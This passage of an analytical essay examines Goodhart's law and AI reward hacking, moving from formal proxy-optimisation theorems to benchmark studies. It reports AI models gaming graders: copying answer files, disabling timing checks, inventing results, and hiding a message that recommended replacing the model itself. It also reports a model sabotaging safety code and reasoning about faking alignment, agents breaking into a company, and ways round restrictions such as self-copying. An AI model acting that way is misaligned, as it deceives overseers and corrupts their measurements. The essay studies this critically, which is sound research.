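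Pernu's alternative comes from control theory, the engineering study of how one system regulates another. A controller relies on a signal about its target, and the target changes in response to the controller. Because each adapts to the other, an observer has to take a wider view to decide which one is in control. For Pernu, a merely inaccurate signal doesn't count as proxy failure.

John and colleagues defend their language as useful and concise, and loose wording doesn't necessarily make a theory wrong. But Pernu's version would change which cases belong in the class. Banks that invented new kinds of deposit and rat catchers who cut off tails were adapting to a controller, but the patients in the stroke data were not. Pernu would presumably exclude the patients, although Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme can include them. People who agree that "Goodhart's law" covers both institutions and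 AI may therefore have different sets of cases in mind. Manheim and Garrabrant are right to admit that the term may have become ambiguous, and their own four kinds have not settled what it covers. Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* proposes an entirely different way to classify the causes.

To judge whether two failures share a mechanism, we can ask whether the same remedy works for both. A second, independent measure helps with regressional failures of any origin. For example, a university can interview its top exam scorers, and a developer can test the highest-scoring version of a model on fresh questions. In both cases, the luck that raised the first score is unlikely to recur.

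If inspectors keep secret which week they will count a hospital's waiting patients, the hospital can't make a special effort for that week. But hiding the reward rule from a simple learning algorithm achieves nothing, because the algorithm uses only the scores. Appeals to conscience, fines and the threat of dismissal likewise act on people who can anticipate them. Premise 3 is therefore sound as a claim that selection on an imperfect measure favours whatever raises that measure easily. It is much weaker as a claim that AI training will repeat what rat catchers, factory managers and bankers did, because those people were responding to a rule they understood.

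## When optimising a proxy does harm: the formal results

Selecting on an imperfect measure can waste effort without worsening results on the actual goal, so premise 4, that stronger optimisation makes the failure worse, needs a separate argument.

The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein states an especially strong form of the premise. He thinks that teaching to standardised tests can make education as a whole worse, and he compares this to overfitting. He generalises the comparison into a "strong version of Goodhart's law": if people optimise a measure effectively, the thing it was meant to measure will get worse, and eventually much worse than if they had done nothing.

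He also explains that the optimiser's curse can't support this claim, because the option that looks best may turn out worse than expected and still be better than the alternatives.

Sohl-Dickstein lists further examples, from obesity to a company that turns the solar system into paperclips, but calls the list "possibly facile". One of his own demonstrations counts against a simple reading of premise 4. He fitted three models to ten data points. A model with 4 adjustable parameters was too weak to match the points exactly but followed them smoothly. One with 10 parameters matched them exactly but varied wildly everywhere else. One with 10,000 parameters matched them exactly and was smooth in between. The worst failure therefore came at an intermediate strength. He reports that making models bigger works surprisingly well in practice, but warns that this may not reassure anyone worried about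 very powerful AI.

Overfitting is a real and familiar case of harm from too much optimisation, but it can't show when optimising other proxies will do harm too. Several researchers have tried to work that out mathematically.

### Leaving out something valuable

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who relies on a robot to improve the world. The person values L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, and every attribute uses some of them. The person can describe only J of the attributes to the robot (J < L), and the robot increases a proxy that depends on those J alone.

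They prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly without affecting the proxy and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes. The proxy would rise, so the robot could not have settled there.

This makes Russell's argument about ignored variables more precise, because the model assumes that everything competes for the same resources. The assumption is sometimes true. The English hospital that cancelled follow-up eye appointments, for example, presumably used the same doctors and rooms to see new patients.

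Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that ranks posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true value is the sum of all four. The squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the site starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, a total of 16. If the program shifts resources evenly, it passes through 5 units of each, a total of 20, the highest possible. It then continues until it has about 7.1 units each of revenue and engagement and no diversity or well-being, a total of 14.1.

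The theorem about omitted attributes leaves open whether the final state is bad, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it might even be the best available. They therefore add a condition called compactness, which roughly means that gains in some attributes can't make up for unlimited losses in another. Anyone who keeps changing the attributes in one direction must eventually run out of resources or see true value fall below any level chosen in advance. Given compactness, they prove that optimising the proxy can push true value arbitrarily low if some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

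### Neth's example

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, examines this result with a case small enough to work out by hand. A world has two valuable features, x and y, which might be happiness and beauty, and its true value is x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them as follows:

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. True value is highest, at about 6.64, when x and y are both about 3.32. An optimiser that maximises x ends with y = 0. Since 2^0 is 1, that leaves 19 for 2^x, so x and true value are both about 4.25.

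Whether this counts as harm depends on where the world started. A world that started at (3, 3), worth 6, has lost about 1.75, while one that started at (2, 2), worth 4, has gained about 0.25.

Neth doesn't specify the optimiser's route. But if the optimiser first uses up any spare resources and cuts y only when it has to, even the world that gained would have been better off had the optimiser stopped early.

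| Stage | x | y | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Spare resources used up | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| y cut to 1 | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| y cut to 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Giving up both units of y adds only a quarter of a unit of x. The proxy is a modest success if we compare the end with the start, but a failure if we compare the end with the peak. Writers who say that over-optimisation makes things worse don't always specify which comparison they mean. A warning that AI will do harm, rather than less good than it might, requires comparing the end with the start.

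Neth uses the example to argue that compactness is too weak a condition. The example satisfies it, yet the world that began at (2, 2) still gained, because y could not fall below zero. The theorem guarantees a loss only if the omitted feature can fall far enough, which may not be possible in a given case.

Neth also argues that compactness is too strong, because it excludes any scale of value that has a floor, and surely a proxy can fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Suppose someone converts x + y to a scale from 0 to 1 that keeps every world in the same order. Compactness no longer holds, but an optimiser that starts at (3, 3) still makes the world worse.

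He proposes two conditions instead. Minimal Balance holds if every best possible world keeps at least one omitted feature above its minimum. An optimiser that drives every omitted feature to its minimum then can't produce a best possible world. The condition fails if the omitted feature adds less value than the same resources would add elsewhere. For example, if resources limit x + y to at most 5, true value is x + 2y and the proxy is y, the optimiser ends at (0, 5), the best possible world, with a value of 10.

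Actual Balance is a more demanding condition on the present world. It holds if some omitted feature is currently above its minimum and every possible world with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Optimising the proxy must then eventually leave things worse than they were. A world at (3, 3) meets this condition, because no world without y is worth more than 4.25, but a world at (2, 2) does not.

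Actual Balance is easier to apply than compactness, but it assumes much of what premise 4 is supposed to establish. The theorem already implies that every omitted feature falls to its minimum, and Actual Balance adds that such a world would be worse than ours. Neth defends the assumption by arguing that the present world is at least somewhat well-rounded. A university department that starts counting publications, for instance, presumably does some significant research already, and no number of extra papers would make up for losing all of it. This defence is persuasive for a department, but whether it applies to an AI system depends on which features the system's reward omits and whether the system can affect them.

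All these results concern where optimisation ends up. As Neth acknowledges, they don't show how soon true value starts to fall or whether a real system will ever get that far. Events outside the optimiser's control might also keep the omitted features above their minimum, though he thinks it unwise to count on this.

### How large the errors can get

A proxy can also mislead because it measures the right thing inaccurately. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) starts from regressional failure, in which the measure equals the goal plus an error. It examines how well the highest-scoring options meet the goal as selection becomes stricter. The result depends on how likely very large errors are, which is described by the tail of the error's distribution.

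A hypothetical example shows why the tail matters. Suppose that 10,000 people apply for a course and half of them are suitable. Suitable applicants score 1 and unsuitable ones score 0, except that clerical errors add between 10 and 1,000 points to the scores of 100 people, 50 suitable and 50 unsuitable. If the course admits the top 5,000, then 4,950 of them (99 per cent) are suitable. If it admits only the top 100, it gets the 100 people with clerical errors. Stricter selection therefore reduces the suitable share from 99 to 50 per cent, which is what a lottery would produce on average.

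El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove results like this for several standard distributions. Very large errors are much more common under a power law than under a bell curve, where they are extremely rare, because under a power law doubling the size of an error divides its probability by about the same factor however large the error already is. An exponential distribution falls between the two. In the cases below, the error is independent of the goal.

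| Distribution of the goal | Distribution of the error | Effect of ever stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Bell curve | The goal keeps improving, though the measure slowly becomes a poorer guide among the top options |
| Even spread from 0 to 1 | Exponential | The goal improves and then levels off |
| Even spread from 0 to 1 | Power law | The goal improves, then falls back to its average without selection |
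| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The measure remains an excellent guide |
| Power law | Power law with a much thicker tail | Among the top options, higher scores eventually go with lower values of the goal |

Premise 4 is therefore false for some distributions and true for others, even though the measure may look equally accurate at first. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that with thick-tailed errors, even a measure whose correlation with the goal is 0.9 may become counterproductive when selecting less than the top 49 per cent of options. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. But the point at which harm begins varies widely. In one of their calculations with two power laws, it began only when selection was strict enough to pass about one option in four million.

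Selection can do worse than a lottery only if the errors are related to the goal. If all 100 clerical errors had benefited unsuitable applicants, none of the 100 people admitted would have been suitable. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an extreme version in which the error averages zero at every level of the goal, but very large errors are most likely where the goal's value is lowest. As selection becomes stricter, the expected value of the goal falls without limit.

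Gaming can create this kind of relationship, because the behaviour that inflates the score can also keep the goal from being achieved. A bank employee who spends the day opening accounts that nobody wants gets a high score but neglects useful work, and a program that circles to collect points can't finish the race. These examples are a reason to expect some high scores to be worthless, but they don't show that the most harmful behaviour will get the highest scores, as the extreme version requires.

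El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a program that recommends content to a user whose tastes shift towards whatever the program has already shown. The measure underestimated how strongly past content would influence the user, but its correlation with the goal was still 0.8 across the 100,000 candidate programs they generated. The candidate that did best on the goal scored 56,539 on it, while the one that did best on the measure scored 61,099 on the measure but only 986 on the goal. They don't consider this compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that a modest mistake about how people react can ruin the outcome even when nobody games the measure.

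In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption that errors are independent of the goal. They call a failure benign if the goal still rises to its maximum while, among the top options, its correlation with the measure falls to zero. A failure is weak if the goal stays below some level short of its maximum, and strong if the goal falls to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had used "strong" for any case in which further optimisation harms the goal. By the newer definitions, the course that admitted people with random clerical errors suffered a weak failure, and it would have suffered a strong one if only unsuitable applicants had benefited from the errors.

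If the goal and the error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, Majka and El-Mhamdi find that the failure is benign whether or not the two are related. They also construct a case with thick-tailed errors in which large errors go with small values of the goal. In that case, the expected goal falls to zero, its minimum, as the required score rises, and it falls faster if the tail is thinner. In one setting, raising the required score tenfold cuts the expected goal to a hundredth, but with a thinner tail it cuts it to a thousandth. So "thick tails are dangerous" is not a safe general rule, because how the errors relate to the goal can matter as much as their size.

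### Stopping in time

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain geometrically why the true reward can rise and then fall during training on a proxy. They describe each strategy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible strategies form a solid with flat faces, and a reward is a direction in which training tries to move. If the angle between the proxy reward and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction at first raises both. Once training reaches a face of the solid, it can only move along that face, which may lower the true reward.

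As training continues, each step of a given length usually raises the proxy reward by less, and a designer can use this slowdown to decide when to stop. Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and true rewards is at most θ. Karwowski and colleagues prove that training can't reduce the true reward if it stops once the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times its greatest possible value. If θ is 30 degrees, that means stopping when the gain has fallen to half its maximum.

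In Karwowski and colleagues' simulations of small artificial worlds, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments run without the rule. They call this pattern common but not universal. The figure depends on the worlds and rewards they chose to generate, so it isn't a base rate for AI systems that people use. The rule prevented every such fall, but it also stopped training that would have helped. The average loss of reward was between 10 and 44 per cent, depending on the type and size of the world.

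Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing the proxy as the world changes. They prove that an optimiser can reach the best possible state if the proxy always tracks the features that currently matter most and least, while all other features stay fixed. Neth objects that this requires people to measure every feature and how much true value depends on each, which would leave them little need for a proxy.

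He prefers a more modest rule: stop as soon as things seem to be getting worse, then look for a better proxy. People then need to judge only whether true value is rising or falling, but even that can be hard, because the harm may be delayed or something other than the optimiser may have caused it. With AI, the system must also let people switch it off. The stopping rules therefore shift the dispute over premise 4 from optimisation itself to whether people will notice the damage in time and still be able to act on it.

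### From harm to catastrophe

A small error in a proxy can do great harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) illustrates this with a system that mistakes a means for an end. In an example with invented numbers, a system earns 100 points each time it reaches its real goal but must then wait about 1,000 steps before trying again, so it averages roughly 0.1 points a step. The proxy mistakenly awards 5 points for every step spent at a useful stopping place on the way. The system then scores best by staying there forever, and it never reaches its real goal. The paper's result depends on the long wait after each success, so it doesn't show that small errors are usually this harmful.

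Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make the most direct case for premise 4 in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They study an agent that knows its environment and maximises a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. They argue that the result tends to be catastrophic if the agent is capable enough, and they give conditions under which this provably happens.

Marklund and colleagues call an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between two reference points. The first is the value of acting with no knowledge of the world or of what people want. A humanoid robot with an untrained controller, for example, falls over. The second is the value of pursuing an arbitrary goal with great skill. A superintelligent robot that did this might rearrange the world into something nobody would recognise. The definition assumes that the skilled robot does far more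 damage than the one that falls over.

Under their conditions, a competent agent is dangerous in a way that an incompetent one is not. Limiting the agent's abilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results, so the curve again rises before it falls. In principle, a designer could avoid the need for this limit by specifying the objective more fully. But a proxy built from a k-bit message can't contain more than k bits of information about what the designer wants, and they argue that a safe objective would need impractically many bits.

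This supports premise 4 for an agent that can rearrange the world and whose objective never changes. Marklund and colleagues note that most published examples of reward hacking are benign and that designers can typically fix them by changing the objective. Their result therefore does not show how capable a system must be before it becomes dangerous, or whether people will have stopped correcting it by then.

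In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) consider the most extreme version of the premise. They define "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law" as the hypothesis that pursuing almost any goal to the extreme will lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true, but ask what a mathematical model would have to contain to be informative about it.

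They start from a typical argument for the hypothesis. People can't specify their values perfectly, because concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in physical terms. A system with a flawed goal has a reason to disrupt its surroundings, since it can use almost anything as a resource. Enough disruption would kill humans, who depend on those surroundings. Restrictions won't prevent this, because a sufficiently powerful system can find a way round them.

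A model that tests this argument has to represent each of its steps:

- Concepts such as "human" and "harm" can't be basic elements of the model. An agent with one button for helping and another for harming would tell us nothing.
- The agent must be able to alter or dismantle almost anything.
- Some outcomes must represent human extinction. In the boat-racing game, a crash might kill the captain, but that isn't enough.
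- The agent must have at least one way round restrictions. It might influence other agents, copy itself, tamper with safeguards that are part of its world, or exploit something its designers didn't know about.

A rigorous proof requires a model simple enough for experts to work out the best strategies, and the modellers must also have tried to represent reality reasonably accurately. These demands conflict because every added feature makes the model harder to solve. Experiments are not an easy substitute, since they might require building the systems that people are worried about. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the danger, if there is one.

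By the standards of Kovarik and colleagues, none of the simpler models is enough to settle whether optimising a proxy would cause extinction. Neth's example, for instance, treats happiness and beauty as basic quantities and includes nobody who could die. Even a proof of the hypothesis would not be a forecast, because the hypothesis is about a goal pursued without limit, and they leave open whether such powerful optimisation is achievable.

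Premise 4 is therefore true of some systems and false of others, depending on facts about each one. The English eye clinic shows that a target can divert resources from work that doesn't count towards it, with terrible results for some patients. Showing that an AI system will do something similar requires facts that a story about an institution can't supply, however well documented: what the system's reward leaves out, whether those things compete with the rewarded ones, how large the proxy's errors can get, and how far training will go before someone stops it.

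## What has been measured in AI systems

Experiments can test premise 5, that AI systems game their rewards in practice. Before many such experiments existed, writers on AI risk relied on anecdotes about AI, some of which have the same faults as the stories about cobras and nails.

### The boat, the lists and the tanks

The best-known anecdote comes from OpenAI, which in December 2016 described an agent it had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. Players earn points for hitting targets along the course, but not directly for making progress. OpenAI had assumed that a high score would mean good racing. But the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire and crashed into other boats, yet the agent scored about 20 per cent more on average than human players.

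The evidence for this is far better than for the cobra farms, because the developers described their own system and published a video of it. One such case is enough to prove that reinforcement learning can produce reward hacking.

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, collects similar cases in a public spreadsheet, which Thomas and Uminsky say contains "dozens" of examples. The writer Gwern Branwen has his own list in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. It includes a football robot that earned rewards for touching the ball and learned to vibrate against it, and a program that paused Tetris so that it would never lose. Some entries cite published papers, but Branwen credits one of the most alarming only to what looks like an online username. In that story, a planning program for a Mars mission proposed killing two-thirds of the crew to save supplies.

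Like the institutional stories, both lists lack a denominator. They leave out successes, such as a robot that learned to play football properly, and nobody knows how many training runs there have been. They also omit failures that developers fixed without reporting them, so even their count of failures is unreliable.

The most popular anecdote, about a neural network that the US Army trained to find camouflaged tanks in photographs, is probably untrue. In the usual version, the network did well on photographs that the researchers had held back for testing, but failed on new ones. Someone then noticed that all the photographs of tanks had been taken on cloudy days and all those of empty forests on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

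Branwen collected versions of the tank story going back to 1992 and could not trace any to an original report. They differ on the decade, the army and whether the tanks were American, Soviet or made of plywood. The clue is clouds in some versions and shadows or an accident in developing the film in others. The story was also retold with more certainty. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus called it a "legend" in a 1992 article, but Hubert, a philosopher and critic of AI, dropped that word when he told it in a book the same year.

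The tank story may have begun as a question from the audience at a talk. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled a talk in Los Angeles, about half a century earlier, on a network that detected tanks. He had stood up and suggested that the network was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. Branwen connects this talk with research on aerial photographs in the early 1960s, which is plausible, but Fredkin didn't name the speaker. The researchers were already using a method that removed differences in overall brightness, but they could not easily have corrected a rumour because the Army classified their final report.

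Similar mistakes do happen. Branwen quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, whose student workers photographed insects in alcohol, one species at a time. Bubbles formed differently from day to day, and the resulting classifier identified the species by the bubbles. But in another case, researchers deliberately trained a network to distinguish wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, to test whether people would notice the flaw. A later writer described the flaw as accidental.

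Even if it were true, the tank story would be an example of unrepresentative data, like the stroke model that picked out heavy users of health care. Branwen considers a wrong reward more dangerous, because collecting more data does not correct it and a better algorithm optimizes for it more effectively. He thinks people should stop telling the tank story, partly because a myth is not evidence of how common or serious the problem is.

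### Early experiments on capability and optimisation

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) gave agents flawed proxy rewards in four simulated settings, including road traffic and epidemic control. They varied the agents' capability, for example by changing the size of their neural networks or how long they trained. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward but did worse on the true goal.

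In the traffic setting, the true goal was short journeys for everyone, but one proxy rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks helped cars merge onto the motorway. Above a certain size, the network learned to block the slip road. Traffic on the motorway then moved fast enough to raise the average, while cars on the slip road waited. The change was abrupt, so tests on the smaller networks would have given little warning.

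This supports premise 4 in the settings the researchers studied. But they wrote flawed rewards on purpose, so their results can't show how often developers write such rewards by accident.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true score changes as a language model is optimised more strongly for a proxy score. Having people rate every answer would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" model to stand in for human judgement. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's preferences, optimised answers to score well on a proxy, and then scored those answers with the gold model.

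One of their methods was to generate n answers and keep the one that the proxy rated highest. They measured the distance d between the selected answers and the model's ordinary ones, using the square root of a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The gold score then closely followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy model. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and returns to its starting level when d is 5. Reaching the peak would take about 1,400 answers per question, but undoing the whole gain would take about 200 billion. For reinforcement learning they found a slightly different curve, which also rose and then fell. Larger proxy models, and proxies trained on more data, allowed more improvement before the decline.

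These curves, observed in language models, rise and fall as the theorems on proxies allow. The main caveat is that the gold model was itself only a proxy for human opinion. The experiment shows when the two models' scores diverged, but people might have noticed the answers getting worse earlier or later.

### Cheating by frontier models

METR, an organisation that measures what advanced AI systems can do, reported in June 2025 that recent models were reward hacking, or cheating on its tests. Its most detailed figures were for OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, o3 reward hacked in 39 of 128 attempts, or about 30 per cent. On a larger and more varied set of tasks, it did so in 8 of 1,087, or 0.7 per cent. METR suggested that the difference was partly because o3 could see the scoring code on RE-Bench.

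Some of the cheating was elaborate. In a task that required a faster program, o3 searched the running grader for the answer the grader had already calculated, returned that answer, and disabled the step that made the timing accurate. METR asked o3 ten times whether this kind of behaviour matched what the user wanted, and it answered no each time.

METR's total includes one task, speeding up a training program, in which o3 cheated in all 21 attempts. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench Reward Hacking Results* describes a later one-week course project that repeated this test. A language model judged that o3 cheated in 10 of 10 runs. Clarifying the instructions did not help, but an instruction with more detail about the situation reduced the number to 3 of 10. With so few runs, the true rate under the new instruction could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

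*Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* likewise found that o3 was by far the most prone to cheating of five models, and that it often cheated even when told not to. The behaviour can be reproduced, although the course project suggests that the right instruction can make it less frequent.

### Benchmarks that count the opportunities

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, so researchers can use it to calculate how often a system fails, which they can't do from a list of failures. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) points out that few benchmarks for reward hacking exist and that the behaviour is hard to measure reliably. Three benchmarks published in 2026 show how much the measured rate of reward hacking depends on the tasks.

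*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models in eight settings, five of which did not involve coding. In one, the model works in sales on the last day of the quarter and can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, it must summarise several articles, but one file is empty, and a model that invents a summary can still pass the check. Every leading model in the study gamed its task at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and two Claude models did so least often.

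In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, the independent researcher Kunvar Thaman gave 13 models longer tasks that could be solved honestly. One task was to find certain identifiers in a large log file, which takes about eight steps. In two steps, o3 found the grader's answer file and copied the answers. Another task was to train and evaluate a model. The checker tested only whether certain numbers were present, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero exploited this by inventing plausible numbers and submitting an empty file as its model.

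Inventing those numbers is fraud rather than gaming, and so is recording an invalid sale as a real one. Researchers generally count both fraud and gaming as reward hacking, so the rates they report combine the two, as the figures for English hospitals do.

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) found the highest rates of reward hacking, in *BAITBENCH*. They gave seven AI agents data-analysis tasks and asked them to get the best score on a public test. Each task contained a shortcut that improved this score but was useless on a second, hidden test. Two language models judged the results and classed 57.1 per cent of runs as reward hacking. Rates ranged from 20.8 per cent for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi's low rate is partly misleading because it recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs.

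To illustrate one of the shortcuts, suppose a program must predict customers' monthly spending from their age and income. One customer's age and income point to £50, but she spends about £70 because of habits that the other data can't predict. If she also appears in the training data, the program can look up her past spending and predict £70. This doesn't help with new customers, and the hidden test contained only new ones.

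Whether the lookup is cheating depends on what the user wants. A shop that mostly serves returning customers would have good reason to use their past spending. In half of the runs, Prasad and colleagues did not tell the agent to avoid such shortcuts, so it could reasonably have taken the public score as the whole task. The other half are better evidence because the instructions warned against this kind of overlap, and the rate in those runs was still 54.0 per cent.

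The hidden test is also a partial check on the judges. In the two tasks with numerical predictions, every run they classed as reward hacking did worse on the hidden test than on the public one, usually by a much wider margin than the other runs. The judges had seen these results, so this isn't independent confirmation. But GLM-5.2, a third judge from a different model family, classed a similar share of runs (59.5 per cent) as reward hacking.

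These benchmarks don't give a single rate of cheating for AI systems. Claude models had the lowest rates in two of them, and a newer Claude model had the highest in the third. The versions, tasks and definitions all differed, so Claude didn't necessarily get worse, but a ranking on one set of tasks is a poor guide to the ranking on another. The figures also don't show how often AI systems cheat in ordinary use, because the researchers chose tasks with opportunities to cheat, and nobody knows how common such opportunities are elsewhere.

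### What raises and lowers the rate

Benchmarks are more informative when researchers change one condition and leave the rest alone.

| What changed | System | Rate before | Rate after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder tasks with the same shortcuts | o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% | *Reward Hacking Benchmark* |
| Harder tasks with the same shortcuts | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 1.2% | *Reward Hacking Benchmark* |
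| Better protected grading | Average of 13 models | 6.5% | 0.8% | *Reward Hacking Benchmark* |
| A warning against shortcuts | Average of 7 agents | 60.2% | 54.0% | Prasad and colleagues |
| A warning against shortcuts | GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% | Prasad and colleagues |
| A warning against shortcuts | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% | Prasad and colleagues |

According to Thaman, models cheat more on harder tasks because they cheat when the shortcut is simpler than the honest solution. The increase for Claude Opus 4.5 is too small to be reliable by itself, but none of the 13 models cheated less on the harder tasks. A developer who found no cheating on easy tasks would therefore be unwise to expect none on harder ones.

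How a model is trained also seems to affect how often it cheats. DeepSeek built V3 and R1-Zero from the same base model, but trained V3 mainly on examples and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. V3 cheated in 0.6 per cent of Thaman's tests and R1-Zero in 13.9 per cent. Their later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models and found that, in each pair, the model with additional reasoning training gamed its tasks more often. The increases ranged from 32 to 170 per cent, so a rate of 10 per cent would rise to between 13.2 and 27 per cent. The increase was much larger in coding tasks than in other tasks. Part of it may reflect greater ability, because some of the models without this training couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat.

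More capable models do not always cheat more. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming problems, more capable Anthropic reasoning models reward hacked less, possibly because they could solve more of the problems honestly. According to the paper, the models may still cheat on harder tasks. This complicates premise 4, because a more capable model has less need to cheat on any given problem, though people will also give it harder problems.

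Thaman hid some of the grader's files and made the checks stricter, among other changes. This reduced cheating without significantly affecting how often models completed the tasks. The result also bears on premise 3. Unlike a simple learning algorithm, language-model agents can read files and work out how a grader operates, so they respond to some of the same precautions as hospital managers or bank employees. In this respect they resemble the people in the institutional stories more than the boat-racing agent does.

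Warnings are much less dependable. In *BAITBENCH*, they helped considerably with GPT-5.4 but made no significant difference for four of the other agents. Asking agents to assess each experiment's validity as they recorded it did not help. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had more success with instructions that named the exact trick to avoid, but note that developers will rarely know all the tricks in advance.

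### Effects beyond the hacked task

Most of the cheating in these tests did no damage outside the test. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of whether learning to cheat changes a model's behaviour more widely. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning to train it on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat, and it also behaved worse in tests unrelated to programming.

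When the researchers asked the model to work on code for a safety research project to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 per cent of attempts. It also sometimes reasoned about pretending to share its developers' aims. This behaviour largely disappeared if the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, even though it kept cheating. This is probably because the model had otherwise learned to associate cheating with being the kind of system that misbehaves.

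Of these experiments, this one comes closest to providing evidence that gaming a score can lead to danger. But the researchers made cheating easy to learn, and *Reward Hacking Benchmark* describes the wider effects as occurring only "under some conditions". The experiment shows that the effect can happen in realistic training, but not how often it does.

Reward hacking also makes a system's abilities harder to measure. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR reported that the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, but over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not regard these figures as robust.

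Cheating can also involve systems outside the test. In August 2026, METR reported that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

### Lessons from a chimp

Statements about what an AI system is trying to do need more support than statements about its score. Summerfield and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that research on AI scheming, in which a system secretly pursues goals its developers don't share, often lacks that support. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

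Some of that research relied on striking anecdotes. The chimpanzee Washoe made the signs for "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. She may have invented a name for it or just noticed some water and then a bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later trained another chimpanzee, Nim, and at first thought Nim was producing sentences. When Terrace studied the recordings, he found that Nim was often imitating or responding to his teachers' signs.

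Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in work on scheming. Researchers report memorable transcripts without saying how often such behaviour occurs, and some studies have no control condition to show what the model would do without the supposed motive. Instructions may also push a model towards behaviour that the researcher then presents as the model's own choice. Summerfield and colleagues do not claim that AI systems can't scheme, but they want researchers to test clear hypotheses and to be more careful with words such as "wants" and "believes".

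The comparison with chimpanzee research is also an analogy, and AI researchers are not necessarily repeating the same mistakes. But it works well as a heuristic, because readers can check an AI study directly for each weakness it suggests. For example, they can check whether an experiment had a control without knowing about the chimpanzee Nim.

Defenders of scheming research can reasonably reply that a carefully recorded transcript proves the behavior can occur, and that waiting for a precise rate before investigating something dangerous would be reckless. Contrived tests also help find failures before they occur naturally, much as engineers deliberately overload a bridge component. But these points don't justify treating the transcript as typical or inferring a lasting goal from it.

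The criticism applies to the lists of reward-hacking anecdotes, but much less to the better experiments, which count attempts and in some cases have good controls. For instance, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues asked a model to sort a user's emails into ones to read and ones to ignore. One message recommended replacing the user's AI email assistant, which was the model's own job. In the control condition, a similar message recommended replacing the assistant for Slack, a messaging program. If the model sorted the first message into the ones to ignore in 30 per cent of runs and the second in 10 per cent, its gaming rate would be the difference, 20 per cent.

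This measure has a small flaw. If the model happened to hide the Slack message more often, the researchers recorded a rate of zero rather than a negative number, so random variation can only raise the average. The control still rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that the model ignores all such recommendations.

The criticism applies more strongly to claims about what models know or intend. Prasad and colleagues used another language model to look for signs that agents had recognised the problem with a shortcut, and found such signs in at least 88 per cent of the cheating runs for six of the seven agents. Thaman found an explicit justification in 72 per cent of cheating episodes where the model's reasoning was visible. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, and a statement that a method might leak information is weak evidence of intent to deceive.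 The same caution applies to METR's suggestion about why the agents attacked Hugging Face.

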